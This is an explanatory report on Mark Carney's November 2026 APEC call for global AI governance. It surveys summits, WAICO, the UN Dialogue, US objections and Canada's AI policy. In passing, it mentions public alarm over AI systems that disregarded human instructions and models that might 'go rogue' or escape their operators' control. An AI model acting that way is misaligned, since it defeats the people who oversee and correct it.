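# Mark Carney's call for global AI governance at the 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen

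## The statement in brief, and the people and bodies involved

On 18 November 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, told reporters in Shenzhen, in southern China, that the absence of global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is "an enormous risk" and that it is "past time" to develop frameworks for it. Carney was there for the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. He had met China's president, Xi Jinping, the day before, and the Canadian government said they discussed AI and trade. EconoTimes, in *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), credited both quotations to the Guardian. It also cited a report by the news agency AFP that Carney had proposed starting cooperation with ways to monitor AI and the sharing of lessons from AI incidents. According to Euronews' *Carney warns lack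 of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026), he cited economic and biological ("biohazard") dangers, as well as dangers to democracy and human dignity.

Carney also spoke that day to the APEC CEO Summit, a business gathering held alongside the leaders' meeting. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the speech in *"Openness, innovation, and cooperation" crucial to Asia-Pacific development, says Canadian PM* (2026), which mentions AI once, alongside supply chains, energy and food security, as an area where the region's economies had managed to deepen their cooperation. The Canadian Press headlined its report *Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China's growth a model for Canada* (2026). Judging by these reports, Carney talked to the executives mainly about growth and trade, and kept his warning about AI for the press.

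Global AI governance means rules, standards and institutions for AI that several countries accept, whether or not they are binding. It does not include national laws or companies' own policies.

### Mark Carney

Carney entered politics after a career in finance and central banking. He grew up in Edmonton, studied economics at Harvard and Oxford, and spent 13 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs before joining the Bank of Canada as a deputy governor in 2003. He became its governor in February 2008, a few months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. From 2013 to March 2020 he ran the Bank of England, the first non-Briton to do so since its founding in 1694. He then served as the United Nations' special envoy for climate action and finance and held senior posts at Brookfield, a Canadian investment company.

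From 2011 to 2018 he also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among major economies through non-binding standards and peer review. The Group of 20 (G20) set it up in 2009 in response to the financial crisis.

Canada's governing Liberal Party chose Carney as its leader on 9 March 2025, after Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Carney became prime minister five days later, having never sat in parliament, and led the party to victory in the general election of 28 April.

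The monitoring and shared lessons in the Shenzhen proposal would be familiar first steps for Carney. For seven years he led the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which could not give governments orders and instead got them to examine the same risks and compare their responses. He took a similar approach to climate change. In a 2015 speech at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, he argued that the worst costs of climate change would fall beyond decision-makers' time horizons, and the FSB then created a task force to develop a common way for companies to disclose their climate risks. The method may not carry over to AI, because bank supervisors have had legal powers to inspect banks for decades, while few governments in 2026 had comparable powers over AI developers.

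### APEC and the Shenzhen summit

Twelve governments founded APEC in Canberra in 1989 to make trade around the Pacific easier. Its members call themselves "economies" rather than countries because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan, which belongs under the name Chinese Taipei. The United States, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Canada, Mexico and Australia are members, but India, Britain and the European Union are not. This membership is lopsided for a discussion of AI, because it includes the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, but not the EU, which has the most extensive AI law of any large jurisdiction.

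APEC officials and ministers meet through the year, and the leaders meet once, usually in the autumn. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. In Port Moresby in 2018, the leaders failed to issue a joint declaration for the first time because the United States and China could not agree on the language on trade. A leaders' declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. Members that want to honour it do so through their own laws, and those that ignore it face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

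Declarations of this sort can still have effects. In 2012 APEC's leaders endorsed a list of 54 environmental products, such as solar panels and wind turbines, on which members were to cut tariffs to 5 per cent or less by the end of 2015, and most of them did. A case from November 1996 may be more relevant to AI. The leaders, meeting at Subic Bay in the Philippines, called for an agreement to remove tariffs on information technology, and within weeks a group of governments concluded one at the World Trade Organization, whose agreements are binding. If APEC has a part to play in AI governance, it is more likely to be providing political support for an agreement made elsewhere, as it did then, than acting as a regulator.

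China chaired APEC in 2026, as it had in 2001 and 2014. The summit, formally the 33rd Economic Leaders' Meeting, was scheduled for 18 and 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Canadian PM in Shenzhen* (2026). The host proposes the year's themes and steers the drafting but cannot overrule other members. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the meetings of senior officials, told a press conference that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. According to the Reuters story published as AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), Chen said that members had discussed safe deployment and responsible application in depth, and had for the first time discussed the role of data in driving AI's growth. Outsiders can learn little from the phrase "important consensus", since every text APEC adopts requires consensus. The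 day before Chen spoke, the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad.

### What "global AI governance" can mean

People use the phrase for arrangements that place very different demands on states. It helps to sort them by strength, from a statement of values to a limit with inspectors checking compliance, and to see how each has worked in a field with a longer record than AI.

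The weakest form of global governance is a set of shared principles that each country decides for itself how to apply. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome which states that cloning a human being is contrary to human dignity and should not be allowed. The declaration did not make cloning a crime or set up a body of inspectors. National parliaments passed any bans that followed. Governments commit to little by signing such principles, so even those with little else in common can agree on them.

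Shared technical standards go further, because they specify numbers and methods rather than values. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed that a bank should hold core capital worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. The Committee has no legal authority, so each country writes the standard into its own rules, and some have weakened it. But a common number lets investors and other supervisors see which countries have done so and react.

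A third form is the exchange of information, and aviation has the best-known system. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft may send representatives, and the investigators should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days. The stated purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Each regulator then draws its own conclusions. No treaty required China, Canada or the United States to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, but all three did. China grounded it the next day. Canada did so on 13 March, after officials saw satellite data showing a flight path similar to that of an earlier crash in Indonesia, and the United States followed within hours.

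Binding limits with verification are the strongest and rarest form. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and open their civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the declared material, install seals and cameras, and take samples to verify the states' declarations. They can do this because plutonium is a physical substance they can weigh. In 1992, they caught North Korea when samples did not match what its government had declared. But North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspect sites, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

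The ranking is rough. The aviation rules rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, so a state that joins this exchange takes on legal duties. The Basel standards reach much deeper into how companies run themselves but are not legally binding. The practical questions are how much a government must reveal or give up, and whether anyone can check.

Sharing lessons from incidents, one of Carney's two starting points, is clearly a form of information exchange. The other, monitoring, is harder to classify. It could also be a form of exchange if governments only tell one another what they have learned about AI models at home. But a right to look inside another country's laboratories would require something close to nuclear inspection, and far more trust than the United States and China had in November 2026. AFP's report, as EconoTimes relayed it, did not make clear which kind of monitoring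 was meant, since it named no organiser for the work and did not explain how countries would take part.

Opponents of global AI governance can be just as vague. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Taken literally, that rules out both an accident-reporting scheme and a world inspectorate, though the United States would have very different obligations under each.

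### What AI could do by late 2026

The most capable general-purpose models of the time, which specialists call frontier AI, worked as agents. Given a goal, they planned the steps, wrote and ran software, searched the web and used other programs, alone or in large teams. Two days after Carney spoke, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the best public models had about a 50% chance of finishing tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimated that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that multiplies it by about ten between one APEC summit and the next. AI systems were also solving problems that specialists had been unable to solve for years. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits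 of efficient computation and had been open since 2002. More than a billion people used AI. The strongest models came from American companies, while the best models that anyone could download and run came from Chinese companies and were some months behind. An arrangement missing either country would therefore leave out either the leading systems or the ones that spread most freely.

### Readouts, and why two of them differ

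Much of the public record of Carney's talk with Xi consists of readouts, which are summaries that governments publish of meetings between leaders. Each side writes its own, often within hours, and does not need the other's consent. By contrast, both governments negotiate the wording of a joint statement, and both can be held to it. A readout reflects what one government wants known about the meeting, so the leaders may have discussed subjects it leaves out.

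Canada and China gave different accounts of an earlier meeting between Carney and Xi, held on 31 October 2025 on the margins of that year's APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. In the readout from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), both leaders "agreed that their meeting marked a turning point". *President Xi Jinping Meets with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens more coolly. It says the relationship "is beginning to recover and improve" and that China "attaches importance" to Canada's stated wish for better relations, which presents Canada as the side seeking them. Both accounts may be accurate. Canadian officials wanted to show voters a result, and Chinese officials had reason not to look eager. By the leaders' next meeting, in Beijing on 16 January 2026, the Chinese tone had warmed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026),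 in a readout with the same title, reported Xi as saying that Gyeongju had marked a turnaround.

Whether a readout attributes a statement to both leaders or only one matters as much as the topics it covers. In the January summary from the Prime Minister of Canada, "both leaders" recognised the depth of ties between the two peoples, but only Carney "welcomed" plans for senior officials to talk more about national security, including drug trafficking and cybercrime. The summary therefore presents the first point as agreed and the second only as something Carney said, without indicating how the other leader replied.

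Accounts of Carney's November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping differ in how much attention they give AI. According to the Canadian readout, as EconoTimes summarised it, the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) mentions AI only between agricultural products and tourism, in a list of fields in which Carney said Canada would seek closer cooperation. The summary of a news release from Carney's office, *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada's strategic partnership with China* (2026), is about new measures to expand trade. The Associated Press story by Castillo (2026), *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US*, covers tariffs, electric cars and Canada's strained relations with Washington, and does not mention AI.

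## International efforts to govern AI from 2023 to summer 2026

Global AI governance existed well before Carney warned of its absence, if non-binding rules count. Between November 2023 and July 2026, governments signed several joint declarations on AI, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature, backed two international scientific panels and held a first UN forum on AI. China also began building its own international AI organisation. Canada took part in most of these efforts. But hardly any of them oblige governments or companies to do anything specific, and outsiders can seldom check whether promises have been kept.

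### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including Canada, China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes their reason for acting together: many of AI's risks cross borders and "so are best addressed through international cooperation". The signatories promised to study those risks jointly and to write policies at home. They set no limits on developers and appointed nobody to check on one another. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including Canada but not China, agreed with leading companies that states should be able to test new models before release. This agreement was voluntary for the companies, and it was the closest the summit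 came to monitoring.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the main commitments came from companies. Sixteen promised to assess risks continuously, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more open, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them.

Safety then became a lower priority. The French hosts called the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, an "action" summit. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, used it to deride "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not join the closing statement, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings. The most lasting result of these meetings may be the government AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States created theirs around the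 time of the Bletchley summit to test models, other countries copied them, and in 2024 ten members, including Canada, formed a network. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre was still convening the network in early 2026.

Outside the summits, the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies that includes Canada, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and named the effort after Hiroshima, where its leaders had met that year. Developers who choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which serves mostly rich countries, runs the scheme, but no inspector checks the answers. The G7 itself seems to have lost interest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,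 2026) reports that officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but G7 leaders left the process out of their texts when they met at Évian, France, a month later.

The only AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024. Non-European states may join, and Canada signed in February 2025. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they have wide discretion in how they handle private companies, which build the most capable models. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, found in August that fewer than half the eligible states had signed and none had ratified.

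### China's own route, 2023 to 2025

About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China's government published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which proposed discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: that each state has sovereignty over how it uses AI, and that AI is a public good that should reach poorer countries. The initiative imposed no obligations. Its choice of the UN mattered more, because every state has a vote there and developing countries are the majority, whereas Britain had chosen whom to invite to Bletchley.

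China set out its plan in more detail on 26 July 2025, when the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and political gathering in Shanghai, released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the document, which calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping raised the proposal that autumn at an APEC leaders' session, which the American president did not attend.

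Much of this language is about safety. A MIRI memo collects examples, such as a Chinese ambassador telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". It also records that Xi and then-President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, so it has a strong incentive to look for encouraging evidence, and most of what it found was statements. Specialists at a closed Brookings discussion in July 2026 disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Tanner and colleagues, who summarise the discussion without naming speakers, report that some thought policymakers would take the risk seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others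 thought recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

### New Delhi, February 2026

In early February 2026 the British government released the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned the series at the Bletchley summit, on the model of the UN's climate science panel, to give them a common account of what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the international team that writes it, with advice from experts nominated by governments. The report does not create any obligations.

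Bengio presented the report later that month at the fourth summit, in New Delhi, where it was not the main focus. India admitted some 300,000 people, and Brookings considered the event more a trade show than a policy conference. The summit produced the Delhi Declaration, which is mostly about spreading AI's benefits and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Its 92 signatories, a mix of countries and international organisations, included the United States, Canada and the rest of the G7. China also signed, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant as saying that "Chinese participation was almost none". Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. The series has no permanent staff to follow up on what earlier signatories promised, and each host sets a new theme.

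### Geneva, July 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which grew out of the 2024 Global Digital Compact, is more inclusive because it is open to all 193 member states. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Six months of consultation had brought in over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments ranked building capacity in poorer countries first in these submissions, while most other groups, such as researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first.

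The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss, and its Geneva meeting produced a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise if countries weigh it against the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. No government is likely to dispute either. A chairs' summary also ranks below a declaration because the delegations do not sign it.

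A 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, supports the Dialogue and published its first report on 1 July. The co-chairs decided against recommending policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Some specialists at the Brookings discussion were encouraged that the panel and the International AI Safety Report list many of the same risks, though this agreement is slightly less significant than it looks because Bengio helps to lead both. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

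### Shanghai, and what became of WAICO

Ten days after the Geneva session opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

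The agreement establishing WAICO takes effect once three states have ratified it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China became the first to do so when its legislature voted on 6 November. Three days later, the spokesman still described WAICO as a body in preparation. When Carney met Xi the following week, WAICO had signatories and a host city but had probably not begun to work.

Canada is not among the 37 members that SESEC lists. The Chinese spokesman did not name the 38th, but it is very unlikely to be Canada, because a G7 country joining would have made news. The list has 16 Asian states, 13 African, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three European: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Besides China, the members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. India and all EU and G7 members are absent. Six of APEC's 21 economies have signed: China, Russia, Indonesia,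 Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei.

The agreement leaves WAICO's character fairly open. According to Magliveras's summary of its articles, members are to help one another build skills, match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, encourage open-source software, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. These activities are limited to civilian AI. A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Members should seek consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of the membership is present. If all 38 ratified, 26 members could hold a valid meeting and 18 of them could make a decision. With only the minimum of three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be an international organisation in name only. None of the purposes or functions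 Magliveras lists includes inspecting laboratories or data centres.

Magliveras nonetheless thinks WAICO could matter, because the UN is not discussing a treaty on AI and an organisation that writes rules first may shape what the UN does later. The specialists at the Brookings discussion said it was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but the membership list contradicts this. SESEC is concerned that a common standard could in practice be a Chinese one, because most members have little AI industry of their own.

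At the opening of the World AI Conference the next day, Xi said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo, the German broadcaster DW reported. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) led with his pledge of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Xi also spoke of preventing loss of control and, in the passage that MIRI quotes, called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Carney's wording was similar four months later, when he suggested starting with monitoring and shared lessons, though Xi's phrase could equally describe a Chinese ministry monitoring Chinese companies or an arrangement between countries.

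Guterres praised WAICO as the natural development of China's 2023 initiative. He then called for "common approaches to testing, risk assessment, and responsibility", anchored in international law and with human rights protected (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General*). WAICO does not yet offer such approaches.

### Why the United States objects

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) sets out the American case most fully. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, spoke in New Delhi on 20 February, before the leaders' statement came out, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He rejected global AI governance entirely and gave reasons, some of which could hold even if others fail.

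Kratsios argued that governance should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and therefore has to be local. He said that people will not trust AI without frameworks that protect them, and favoured national rules written for particular uses and industries. In his view, a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies, weakens competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that fear had kept it from reaching its potential for decades. He also feared that officials who centralise control in the name of safety make tyranny more likely. He concluded that international schemes tend either to be "purely symbolic" or to sacrifice self-determination. He singled out the UN Dialogue, which had not yet met, for its "general atmosphere of fear".

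Kratsios also promoted American technology, inviting other governments to build "sovereign" AI with American chips and models and announcing finance and technical volunteers to help them. American companies lead the market, so their government gains from fewer common rules and more exports. That helps explain why Washington makes its argument so firmly, though it does not make the argument wrong.

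Supporters of international rules reply mainly that AI crosses borders. "Systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders," Guterres said in Shanghai. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Ressa told Kawamori, who interviewed her for the UN's news service, that no single country can deal with the technology alone. In the same piece, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the UN Dialogue, said the leading developers are in two countries, which leaves the others "with a lot of questions". The UN panel's figures support his point, with the United States holding about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent.

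Kratsios's argument for local control seems right for uses of AI, since Canadians can decide for themselves how their hospitals or courts use a model. It works much less well for the model itself, because a government with no view inside the developer's laboratory cannot tell what the system can do or whether it has already failed elsewhere. Self-determination is also a strange reason to give a country for relying on foreign technology. In February 2026, Kratsios told partner countries "it's yours" about the infrastructure American companies would build for them. Tanner and colleagues report that the American government held up the release of Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, that summer, and that many partners in a US-led supply-chain group called Pax Silica then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

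His charge that the declarations are symbolic is harder to dismiss, because they require little of anyone. But he considers only symbolic agreements and surrendering control, and leaves out exchanges like those in aviation, where each regulator still makes its own decisions.

The United States has been more cooperative in practice than its rhetoric suggests. It signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, which Brookings reads as a possible opening for voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but signing required nothing of it and so is weak evidence. The administration sent a White House adviser to Geneva rather than a minister. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the Americans argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap, open models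 as a public good. Washington also organises countries when it likes the terms, and in June 34 of them joined it in a statement on AI and growth. It opposes any body that could tell American companies what to do, so it might accept a voluntary scheme for sharing lessons but would not accept inspectors.

### What was missing by autumn 2026

| Effort | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do | Who checks | What it has produced |
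|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Varies; the US and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | Nothing binding | Nobody | Declarations, company pledges, a network of testing institutes |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Developers who volunteer | Answer a questionnaire | No outside inspector | Companies' reports on themselves |
| China's Initiative and Action Plan, 2023 and 2025 | Issued by China; open to all | Nothing binding | Nobody | The proposal for WAICO |
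| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | States that ratify; none by August 2026 | Keep the use of AI within human rights law | The parties, once in force | Signatures |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists, with government nominees as advisers | Nothing | Not applicable | Two full editions |
| WAICO, signed July 2026 | 38 states, without the US | Pay annual contributions, once in force | No inspectors | A founding agreement |
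| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing | Nobody | A chairs' summary |

The biggest gap was that no treaty in force restricted what AI developers could build or release. The EU's AI Act was binding but covered only one region, and in summer 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

AI incident reporting has begun piecemeal. California's SB 53 provides for public reporting in four categories of risk, and officials in California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD has a classification that others could adopt, and incident sharing came up among the G7 leaders at Évian. But there is no cross-border duty to report. Until governments share a definition, a rise in one country's count may only reflect broader criteria for what counts as an incident.

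Verification was further off. The specialists at the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders know little about how the leading laboratories control risk beyond what the companies choose to publish. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but it gives other countries no right to examine them.

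The United States and China both take part in the UN Dialogue, which has one more session to come, and in APEC, which has no power over either of them. They had also agreed to bilateral talks on AI after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, Fortune (2026) reported. But no standing institution that worked on AI safety had both countries as committed members. China belongs to WAICO and the United States to Pax Silica, and several of the specialists feared that these two groups would harden the division between the countries. They expected little from the UN General Assembly in September unless the two governments first cooperated on something specific. Two of the examples Tanner and colleagues give are responding to incidents with models that anyone can download and reporting the risks AI poses to the financial system, the field in which Carney built his reputation.

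## Canada's AI policy and its thaw with China, 2025 to early November 2026

Carney's remarks in Shenzhen followed from Canada's AI policy and its effort to repair relations with China, which had little to do with each other for more than a year. After its AI bill failed to pass, the government was trying to get Canadians to use more AI. The effort to repair relations with China was mostly about farm exports and electric cars, and neither the Canadian nor the Chinese government's account of Carney's first two meetings with Xi mentions AI. International rules for the most capable models became a visible priority in Ottawa only in September 2026, two months before the summit.

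### The AI law that lapsed

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, and to notify a minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The notification rule was a domestic version of the incident reporting that Carney later proposed to other countries. The minister could also have ordered audits and, where harm was imminent, told a company to stop using a system. Critics objected that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and that the minister who promoted the industry would also regulate it. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills.

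Carney's government did not bring the act back. In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon, a former journalist, Canada's first minister for AI, and within weeks Solomon said the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. Narrower bills followed, including Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). The bill would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, lower the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for users who talk of suicide or violence. It would also create a digital safety regulator, which would probably take 18 months to set up once the bill passed, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told the Canadian Press that much would depend on how officials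 worked out the details.

Solomon has also introduced privacy legislation with a right to have data deleted and measures against deepfakes and surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to set a customer's price. These bills deal with harm to users. As news reports describe them, neither would require a developer to submit a powerful model for testing or to report that one had escaped its operators' control. Solomon's partial answer is that older laws still apply. "You can't develop an AI medical device and just release it," he told Jarryd Jäger, a reporter, on 10 November. But he also conceded that an AI system which "goes rogue" is "a real concern" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

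### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Trudeau government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study that concern. It gave the institute C$50 million over five years, much less than the £100 million Britain had given the taskforce that became its own institute. Carney's government has added another C$50 million. Solomon says the institute works on model testing and evaluation, model release and incident reporting.

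No Canadian law obliges a developer to hand over a model, so the institute depends on cooperation, some of which it gets through Britain. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. They promised regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, common work on standards, and better information sharing, and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) adds that sensitive reports would go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canada therefore already had a small working version of what Carney suggested in Shenzhen, but it rests on decades of intelligence sharing that Canada could not extend to China.

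### Growth, and then independence

When Carney hosted the Group of Seven at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI that was about prosperity. They agreed on a competition to help governments use AI and a roadmap to help small companies adopt it, but made no new commitments on testing powerful models. This was in line with Solomon's views at the time and with the Trump administration's.

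The national strategy, AI for All, which Carney launched in Toronto on 4 June 2026, has similar priorities. Canada was among the slowest G7 countries to adopt AI at scale, and the strategy aims to raise adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 and to create 250,000 jobs in five years. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists trust first and sovereignty third among three guiding principles. Under trust, it promises a stronger safety institute and partnerships with "trusted allies". At the launch, Carney warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians (South China Morning Post, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026).

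Eight days later, on 12 June, Anthropic said it had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an order from the Trump administration, which wanted to keep foreign nationals from using them. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (Gillies, 2026) reported that Carney, who was visiting Ireland, said nobody had done anything wrong. "But we will have done something wrong if we just accept this," he continued, and he argued for building alternatives and diversifying.

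On 20 January 2026, four days after meeting Xi in Beijing, Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said, Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that own the largest data centres. Two months earlier, Yoshua Bengio and others had made a more ambitious proposal, that mid-sized economies develop advanced models together. They argued that countries unable to build their own would otherwise have to choose "between dependence and weakness", as quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

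Independence and safety can conflict as aims, because a coalition that builds its own frontier model adds another developer for everyone to watch. But both aims give a country like Canada reason to want common rules, since it has little say over American or Chinese AI companies.

### A Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026, amid public alarm over AI systems that had disregarded human instructions, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon raised the idea with G20 counterparts on 18 September and with the G7 on 22 September. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he said the board would evaluate models before release. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Carney also signed a separate appeal, the Call for Control of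 Frontier AI Models, which appeared on 21 September during the UN General Assembly.

The comparison with finance is limited because the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired, leaves the inspection of banks to national supervisors. An organisation that tested AI models itself would need staff, computing power and access to companies' systems, none of which the board had to ask of a bank. By 10 November Solomon was describing a "cooperative mechanism" that would let countries "get together on" testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release. That is closer to how the board works and much easier for a reluctant government to accept. Canada had published no design, however, so he may only have been describing the same plan more loosely.

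When asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and turned to domestic legislation. But he claimed a "very leading" role in one respect, citing a C$150 million investment in Bengio's attempt to build a safer kind of AI, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Jäger attributes that sum to Canada and Germany together.

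### The Paris Call

The most detailed text on AI safety that Carney's government had signed before Shenzhen was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global problems. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

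Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as government signatories. The ten company signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also names four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero, and says others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, probably because they had joined in the meantime, bringing the number of governments to nine. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation.

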